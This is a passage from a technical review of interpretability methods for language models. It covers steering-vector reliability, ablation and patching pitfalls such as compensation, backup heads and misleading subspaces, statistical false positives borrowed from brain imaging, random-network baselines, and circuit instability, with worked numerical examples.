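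The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept less than the probes did. This suggests that the way to detect a concept is more consistent across models than the way to change it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a difference within each model. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so losses near 1 look small. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 keeps 83% of the above-chance score, but the corresponding d′ falls by more than a third, from 2.9 to 1.8. When Sadeghi and Becker used d′ instead, probes transferred better in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps. By Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria, 9 of the 12 comparisons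 were inconclusive.

### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

Steering can work on average but fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, along the mean difference on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and attitudes. For each question, they measured how steering changed the model's preference between the answer that showed the behaviour and the one that did not. The preference moved in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, and on 3% to 50% of them in individual sets. These figures include even tiny changes in preference, so the model may still have chosen the same answer to many of these questions.

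Two properties of the activations predicted where steering would work. The first was how closely the differences between the activations for each question's two answers agreed in direction. Steering had larger effects and failed on fewer questions in datasets where these differences pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is their average, so it can point away from the individual differences when they disagree. If two questions have differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either. The second property was d′ along the mean difference, and steering was less reliable where the two classes overlapped along that line.

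However, different steering vectors could work about equally well. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats with different instructions and examples. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly better than the others. This is possible if the vectors share a part that affects the behaviour and differ in parts that do not. For example, if two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with the effective direction, and their other parts are perpendicular, their cosine with each other is 0.25. A successful steering vector therefore does not have to be the direction in which the model represents the behaviour.

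Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. That would explain the low agreement between examples, but so would a dataset whose questions did not all measure the same behaviour. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

Mehrafarin and Konstas give a more extreme example of directions that differ between inputs. They had two models solve problems step by step, then copied activations from these solutions into runs in which the model had to answer immediately. For each question, they averaged the copied activations that led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that did not. Rotating the model's activation to point in this direction raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they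 instead used one average direction for each task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without steering.

The high accuracies show that a direction can work well for one question even when the average over similar questions does not help. Choosing the activations required knowing the correct answers, so the accuracies are not evidence that the method could answer new questions.

Two classes can differ even when their means are the same. Suppose a unit has values of 2 and −2 in one class and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other. Both averages are zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the steering vector, although its absolute value separates the classes perfectly. Pham and colleagues prove that taking the mean difference after a random nonlinear transformation can capture such differences in variance. Their proof assumes that the model's features are independent and bell-shaped within each class,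 which may not be a good approximation for features that are usually inactive.

### Removing nuisance variation from a steering vector

Variation that is the same in both classes makes detection harder, but with enough texts it cancels out of the mean difference. A property that is more common in one class remains in it. Suppose a positive tone raises unit 1 by 1 and the topic of food raises unit 2 by 1. If 90% of the positive texts and 50% of the negative ones are about food, the mean difference is (1, 0.4). Steering with it would make the model more positive and also more likely to write about food.

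Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove such nuisance variation without labelling it. Their method needs texts for several concepts. It finds directions along which the target concept's activations spread widely around the average of all the concepts, while the other concepts' activations do not. It then keeps only the part of the steering vector along these directions. If texts about many concepts vary in topic, the method should discard the topic. It might also discard parts of the target concept that the other concepts share.

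They tested this on ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the training texts from a single topic, which added a known nuisance. Without the new step, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its score for steering quality fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. With the step, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by only 12%, to 0.543. Removing the topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583. The test shows that the method can remove one strong, planted nuisance, but not how much it reduces the many weaker ones in ordinary datasets.

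In broader tests, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. Xenos and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately for each concept. With fixed settings, the method was not always the best. On personality traits in Llama, for example, it scored 80.1, while the strongest alternative scored 82.9.

Asking a model to express a concept can also work better than steering it. The AxBench benchmark scores how well a model expresses a concept while still following instructions and writing fluently. In Llama, a short instruction in the prompt scored 0.97 out of 2, while the tuned steering method scored 0.78.

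## What ablating and patching a model's components can show

Steering can change a model's behaviour without showing which parts of the model normally produce it. Researchers look for those parts by removing or replacing the activation of one component at a time, much as neuroscientists silence one brain area at a time.

### One prompt, two runs and a patch

Suppose a researcher uses activation patching to find which components make a model continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". The researcher first runs the model on this sentence and records the scores of the two words. The researcher then runs the model on an altered sentence, "The key near the cabinet", and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head, one of the units that work in parallel in an attention layer. Finally, the researcher runs the original sentence again, replaces that component's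 activation with the stored one, and lets all later components recompute.

The component's effect is the patched run's output minus the unaltered run's output. Here the output is the margin, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The scores are invented.

| Run | "are" | "is" | Margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 6 | 2 | 4 | |
| Altered sentence | 2 | 6 | −4 | |
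| Original, head 1 patched | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Original, head 2 patched | 5.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

Changing the whole sentence moves the margin by −8, and patching head 1 alone moves it by −3. The result depends on the altered sentence. If that sentence had been "The keys near the table", patching head 1 would probably have had almost no effect, because the stored activation would also have come from a plural subject.

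Ablation works the same way but uses a replacement meant to remove the component's information. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on unrelated text. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took replacements from 15 other prompts because the ablation's effect varied considerably from one replacement to another.

Neuroscientists can rarely intervene this cleanly. When Katz and colleagues silenced area LIP in monkeys, for example, an unrecorded area might have taken over. In a language model, a researcher can record every unit, replay the same input, and set any component to any value. The researcher can also hold all the other components at their original values to measure the component's direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. The effects in the table are total effects, because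 the later components could respond. McGrath and colleagues add that researchers know a model's causal structure completely, down to each weight, but that the weights have no obvious meaning.

### Compensation by later layers

In a model with 7 billion parameters that completed 1,209 factual statements, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a component was smaller than the direct effect. The total effect should usually be larger if other components depend on the ablated one. In one example, after they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Some late perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the most probable token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

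Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from training with dropout. This model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate when a single attention head is ablated. They found this in several models and on ordinary text. In their illustration, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The compensation was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly between tokens.

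Part of this compensation happens without any other component responding. A model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length before computing the token scores. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing that head shortens the vector by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.5/0.98, or about 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

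Recent work suggests that another part comes from corrections the model makes even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors would have a cosine near zero. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

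Suppose a component adds 1 to a score and the next layer normally subtracts 0.7 of it. Ablating the component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. An experimenter might conclude that the model had compensated for the loss, when the next layer just had nothing to subtract. This cannot explain every case, because GPT-2 compensates for lost heads even though its layers don't subtract part of what the previous layer added.

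A model may therefore use a component even if ablating it has a small total effect. Researchers can check by also measuring the direct effect, or by recording which later components change after the ablation.

### Two pathways to one answer

Single ablations can also miss a component when another one does the same job. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing only one rock at a time would make it seem that neither mattered, because the bottle would break each time.

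Suppose a model gives the correct answer a score of 10 and has two pathways, A and B, that could contribute to that score. The table shows the change in the score after each ablation.

| How the score depends on the pathways | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Both are necessary | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Either is sufficient | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| B takes over when A fails | 0 | 0 | −10 |
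| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows look identical until the researcher removes both pathways, which shows whether the pair matters. Joint ablation cannot separate the third row from the fourth, but recordings can. B is active in the original run if either pathway is sufficient, whereas a backup B becomes active only after the researcher removes A. Mueller also recommends the reverse experiment, adding a component's activation to a run in which it is normally inactive. If the score starts at 0, switching on A alone would raise it to 5 in the first row, leave it at 0 in the second and raise it to 10 in the third.

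GPT-2-small, a model from 2019, has a well-studied backup system. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John" as the next word. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

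Researchers cannot test every combination in this way. GPT-2-small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues started from a set of three heads already thought to matter. They ablated each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the starting set removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew. This method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. The method's score fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so it was not just detecting heads that matter more in any damaged model.

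They also prove that some backups can't be detected in the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, single-ablation effect and influence on the output under tiny changes as a component that does nothing, so no score computed from these three measurements can tell the two apart.

This method needs a starting set, which researchers may not find if the output is overdetermined. If two pathways are always active and either is enough to produce the output, ablating single components will reveal neither. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a case in a large language model, and that several causes of one output usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a possible case, in which parallel pathways write the same answer during step-by-step reasoning, each using a different part of the text.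 The effects of these pathways might also add up. To find out, researchers would have to remove the pathways one at a time and then together.

A search for backups can also find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, then repeated the search on what was left and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could still have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections.

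### A direction that opens an unused pathway

Patching can also make an unused part of a model look important. The risk is greatest when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens in a network of three units. For an input x, the units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network returns x, and the signal passes through the third unit.

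An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the first run from the second along the direction that weights the first two units equally gives those units the second run's sum, 5, but keeps their original difference, 1. They become 3 and 2, while the third unit stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero in ordinary runs, so the patch changed the output by using a difference in the first unit to switch on the second.

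Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2-small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to patch by trying to produce a chosen change in the output. Patching one direction in a perceptron reduced the margin between the names by 46.7%, but patching the entire perceptron, which should include anything that direction carries, increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

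In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, disputed both the label "illusion" and the evidence. They applied the last of these tests to the third unit in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and that unit failed too. With the disconnected part removed, patching from 1 to 5 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything.

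The reply shows that this test alone cannot identify a misleading direction, but it does not explain why one direction in GPT-2 has a large effect when the whole perceptron has almost none. Makelov and colleagues accept that the perceptron might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but consider this unlikely because they would expect to find similar directions in many perceptrons. The low rate of changed answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if several components each supply part of a signal, patching one could halve the margin without reversing it.

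### Activations outside their natural range

Researchers later studied, more generally, what happens when a patch creates an activation that no text would produce. This can easily happen even when each patched value occurs naturally. Suppose a model's activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but a patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that, for nearly every shape, patching single coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the natural range. They also found such activations with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. Christopher Potts,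 a co-author of the paper, had also co-written the 2024 reply.

A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can give misleading results if it activates a normally inactive pathway. Grant and colleagues reduced departures with a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones, but they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

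Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test with a known answer. They added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. After a patch made a model give the expected answer, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see whether the answer changed back.

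The distance between a patched activation and natural ones did not show which successful patches were misleading. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", patches that worked through a hidden pathway were usually closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's own computation. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the model's answer when it acts through a hidden pathway.

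When the hidden pathways were present during the search's training and easy enough to detect in single units, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on them. On choosing "is" or "are", the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in one Qwen model. A method that searches for any direction with the right effect will use a shortcut if it is easier than the model's normal route. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to less than 5%, but the search also succeeded somewhat less often.

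These results show what can happen when hidden pathways exist, but not how common such pathways are. To look for naturally occurring pathways, Liu and Chen limited each later unit to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the margin disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on activity outside those ranges. The exceptions came from a search barred from the most important directions. In Qwen, about 30% of that search's successes on "is" and "are" looked suspicious.

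The low figure is only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes when single units left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The test checks each unit's range separately and ignores covariance, so it could miss a state like the one in the earlier steering example, where two units that usually rise and fall together moved in opposite directions. Comparing activity with similar natural states caught more of these cases, but not in every model and task.

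Control patches can rule out the simpler possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations at two neighbouring tokens while a model stated its confidence in an answer. Both patches stayed equally close to natural activations, but one restored 24.3% of the original confidence and the other restored none, a difference that general disruption cannot explain. However, given Liu and Chen's results, staying close to natural activations is not evidence against a hidden pathway.

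### From a represented variable to an organised mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions these experiments can support. The paper distinguishes information that a model represents from information it uses, a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and the roles of single components from the organisation of the whole mechanism. It adds that every conclusion depends on the method of measurement, and that choosing a neuron, a direction or a circuit as the unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis to test.

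A probe can show that a model represents information about a label, or about something correlated with it, but showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Patching whole components between two closely matched sentences tests this fairly well, because the replacement activations at least come from a real run. A patch along a learned direction needs further checks, since the search may have found a pathway that the model does not normally use. Existing methods can therefore often show that a component is causally relevant for a particular pair of inputs. Proving that a component is irrelevant is much harder, because it requires ruling out every backup that could compensate for its removal.

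A causal role is a claim about what the component does. In the first example, head 1 might detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the end of the sentence, or raise the score of "are" directly. An effect of −3 is compatible with all three roles. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions that differ between the roles, including which later activations should change and which should not. They cite the songbird experiments by Otchy and colleagues as an example of a large effect that reveals little about an area's own function.

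Makelov and colleagues provide a good example of a test for a role. Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that some heads control whether later heads attend to the first or the second name. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that would most shift the later heads' attention between the names. Patching along this direction changed which name the model rated more likely in 45% of cases, although the direction had not been trained to change the answer. Existing methods can therefore establish a role, but this test relied on detailed knowledge of one narrow task in a small model.

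Showing how components are organised requires intervening on several of them, as Li and colleagues did when they silenced one side of the mouse premotor cortex and then both. Similarly, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads in GPT-2 while holding the heads they had identified as backups at their original outputs. The margin fell sharply, which shows that the change in the backup heads had been preserving the answer.

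Researchers have to test a whole causal chain as well as its individual links. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that makes a hiker duck, which saves the hiker's life. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen. Likewise, component A can affect B, and B can affect the output, even though changing A leaves the output the same. The number of possible combinations soon makes a complete test impractical.

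In their last step, Hu and colleagues ask which parts of an explanation stay the same under different conditions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that changing the input texts led a circuit-finding algorithm to select different sets of connections, but these sets were functionally interchangeable. A difference between two circuit diagrams is therefore weak evidence that the model computes the answer in two different ways. Exchanging the circuits and comparing the model's outputs is a more direct test.

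## False and unstable findings in brain imaging and in interpretability

An analysis can show convincing structure in a system that has none, or show different structure each time a researcher repeats the analysis. Neuroscientists encountered both problems in brain imaging and developed remedies for several of the causes. Researchers who study language models now make the same errors, and some others that those remedies do not fix.

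### 130,000 tests on a dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A common analysis method found spots in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to follow the task. A typical fMRI scan has about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each voxel has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, about 130 voxels will pass even in a brain with no activity.

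The remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by that number, so keeping the chance of even one false positive to 5% across 130,000 voxels requires a threshold of 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004, for each voxel. A less strict method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. After correction, no active clusters remained in the salmon's brain. *Go Figure* notes that people often cite the study as evidence that fMRI is unreliable, although its message was only that researchers should correct for multiple tests. The study's only figure showed the result before correction, which may have encouraged the misreading.

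fMRI does have other problems. In Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher says that many of the field's published findings are unlikely to replicate.

### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Correcting for multiple tests does not remove the bias that arises when researchers use the same data to choose voxels and to measure the strength of the effect in them. Vul and colleagues criticised this practice in 2009 in studies that correlated brain activity with emotion or personality.

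Suppose 20 people have a brain scan and fill in a questionnaire, and none of the 130,000 voxels in the scan has activity related to their scores. With this sample size, a correlation has to be above about 0.68 or below about −0.68 to pass a significance threshold of one in 1,000. About 130 voxels will pass by chance, and about 65 of those will have positive correlations. A researcher who averages the correlation over those 65 voxels will report a value above 0.68, when the true value is zero. In 20 new people, the same voxels would have an average correlation of about zero. Selecting voxels this way also exaggerates weak but real correlations, and a stricter threshold exaggerates them more, because only the most extreme values pass.

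Also in 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues called this circular analysis. Researchers can avoid it by choosing voxels with one part of the data and measuring the effect in another part, whose noise is independent.

The same error can occur when a researcher probes every layer of a language model and reports the best one. Suppose none of 32 layers contains information about a two-way label, and each probe labels 100 test texts. Each probe's accuracy then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60% on average. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower but still above 50%. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and testing it on another removes the bias.

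### Signals that drift

Slow drift can make unrelated signals correlate, a possibility that Musall and colleagues' control could not rule out, and the effect can be large. Suppose an experimenter measures a neuron's activity and a mouse's posture once a second for 40 minutes, which gives 2,400 pairs of values. If successive values were independent, a correlation of 0.04 would be enough to pass a test at the 5% level. But suppose each signal drifts so slowly that each value correlates at a = 0.99 with the next, and the correlation decays steadily at longer delays. The number of independent pairs is then effectively

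2,400 × (1 − a²)/(1 + a²) ≈ 24.

With so few independent measurements, unrelated signals typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, and more than 80% of unrelated pairs would pass the test. Measuring ten times a second would not help, because the signals would not drift any faster.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris calls these nonsense correlations. One remedy is a stricter test, missing from Musall and colleagues' analysis, that pairs each neural recording with the behaviour from other sessions. By chance, a neuron's correlation with its own session's behaviour would be larger than its correlation with the behaviour from each of 19 other sessions 1 time in 20.

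### A processor with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated an early microprocessor with 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, and analysed it as if it were a brain. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games.

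These transistors carry out small, general operations, and the other games happened not to depend on them in the same way. A researcher who did not know how the processor works might conclude that they are specialised for that one game. The measurements were correct, and the simulation had no random noise to average away, so neither more data nor a statistical correction would have prevented the mistake. The remedy is to test a method on systems whose workings are known before relying on it elsewhere. Liu and Chen did this for language models by planting hidden pathways and checking whether patching would lead researchers to mistake them for the normal computation.

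### Film reviews in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment with Google's 2018 language model BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and computed the principal components at every layer. Several components correlated significantly, at the 5% level, with whether the review was positive. A probe fitted to the activations also predicted this label better than chance on held-out sentences.

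The correlations and the probe need different explanations. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove the correlations. But the probe's success need not be a statistical accident. Even a network with random weights starts from a consistent vector for each word, so the average activation depends on whether a sentence contains words such as "awful". The activations therefore do predict the label, but only because the words do. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it would reduce the probe to chance in both random and trained networks.

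The paper separates four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A correlation arises by chance among many tests | Correct for the number of tests and report the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best linear probe fits a curved representation poorly | Report how badly the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits reproduce the output equally well | Find an intervention on which they disagree |
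| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe detects words, but the researcher concludes that the network computes sentiment | Compare the result with random networks |

Correcting for multiple tests addresses only part of the estimation error, and comparing with random networks addresses much of the mismatch, but neither can show which of two equally good explanations is right. Suppose, as in the earlier ablation example, that either of two pathways, A and B, is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would then both reproduce every output. Testing more inputs would not distinguish them, and neither would preferring smaller circuits. Switching on A when both pathways are normally off would change the output, which rules out the circuit with only B because A has no effect in it. Switching on B would likewise rule out the circuit with only A.

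### What training adds

A random-network null model is a set of networks with the same architecture and random weights, which the researcher analyses in exactly the same way as the trained network. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, at most four may match the trained network if p is to be below 0.05.

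*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to a trained BERT and 100 random versions. With 1,000 film reviews, probes at every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks, though the trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes at the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for the individual words, and the test measures only what training adds beyond that.

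The choice of what to randomise therefore matters. In an experiment on geography, researchers kept the trained word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers after them. They then used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, compared with about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and clearly better than the random layers by the end of the network. The model does learn something about geography in its layers, but most of what the probe finds is already in the word vectors.

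### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model described the texts that activated the feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts had activated it. A feature scored higher when these judgments were more accurate.

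In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest, the random networks scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests the random networks scored well because each word still had a consistent vector. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe, and a network can produce it without learning anything.

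The features themselves differed between random and trained networks. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few words at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual scores miss something important, not that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

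Later work found measures that do separate trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the autoencoders' random starting values, and checked which features recurred. Many features recurred for the trained GPT-2 but few for a version with random weights, even though descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's activations for features directly, without an autoencoder. In random versions of two models, none of 175 features passed its threshold, but in a random version of a third model, 11 did. Both papers test something different from what Heap and colleagues tested, and *The Signs Were Always There* used only one set of random weights per model.

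Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part keeps its random starting values or stays close to them. The partly random versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for using the features to edit the model's knowledge. However, an autoencoder with fixed random directions can still learn when to use each one, and the version that had to stay close to its starting directions could turn each of them by up to 37°. The similar results show that these scores are weak evidence for an autoencoder's particular directions, but they don't show that training it achieves nothing.

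### Circuits that change with the data

Many circuit studies score each connection between a model's components and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. The score is the effect of patching the connection, averaged over a set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) measured how much these scores and circuits vary.

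In GPT-2-small, the exact effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Computing exact effects is slow, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. With one popular gradient method, the standard deviation of the estimates was often larger than their mean.

An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the effect varies widely between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 5% of the mean. But even small errors can change which connections the algorithm keeps. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.02 and 0.98, and the algorithm keeps the one with the larger measured average. If the errors are independent and each average has a standard error of 0.05, the algorithm would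 keep the wrong connection in more than a quarter of datasets. A model has thousands of connections, and many may lie close to the threshold for being kept.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits change. The bootstrap creates new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. They created 100 such datasets and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives averages over GPT-2-small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and up to three tasks.

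| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2-small.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes circuits more than rewording does. However, the rows are not fully comparable, because the paraphrases left out one of the three tasks, choosing between singular and plural verbs. On that task, one Llama model's circuits disagreed with the model about three quarters of the time. New datasets are also finite samples, so if they were the same size as the bootstrap datasets, they should have produced about as much variation. Something other than sampling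 noise probably contributes to the difference.

Changing the method's settings had the largest effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections for a task in which the model completes a range of years. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but their answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. On the task with Mary and John, circuits with six and nine connections shared one, an overlap of 0.071. Both circuits' answers differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

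Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so overlap could be low even when a small set of important connections stays the same and only less important ones change.

### Different circuits with the same function

The two circuits for years show that circuits can have little in common and still work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for different texts were interchangeable. It tested five Pythia models on continuing a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" the correct answer was "D". Some datasets used common words and others used rare words, and the researchers extracted 75 circuits in total. Their algorithm removed connections one at a time if doing so hardly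 changed the output.

Even circuits for words of similar frequency had an average overlap of only 0.385 in the largest model and 0.795 in the smallest. The overlap between circuits for words of different frequencies was just 0.013 to 0.032 lower. The researchers then added the connections that appeared for only one type of dataset to those that appeared for all types. These extra connections improved accuracy on the other datasets 81% to 97% as much as on the type for which the algorithm had selected them, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with that type. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five types of dataset recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

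A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. The method was therefore tested on small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain many of the connections in the common-word circuits. They did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

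This evidence changes how to interpret Méloux and colleagues' results but does not invalidate them. When different circuits all reproduce the model's behaviour, their differences may come from an arbitrary choice among interchangeable connections. That explanation is plausible for the copying circuits in the four larger models, which kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. It does not apply to circuits that disagree with the model on 69% of prompts, because those circuits do not reproduce its behaviour.

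### Subspaces that recur when features do not

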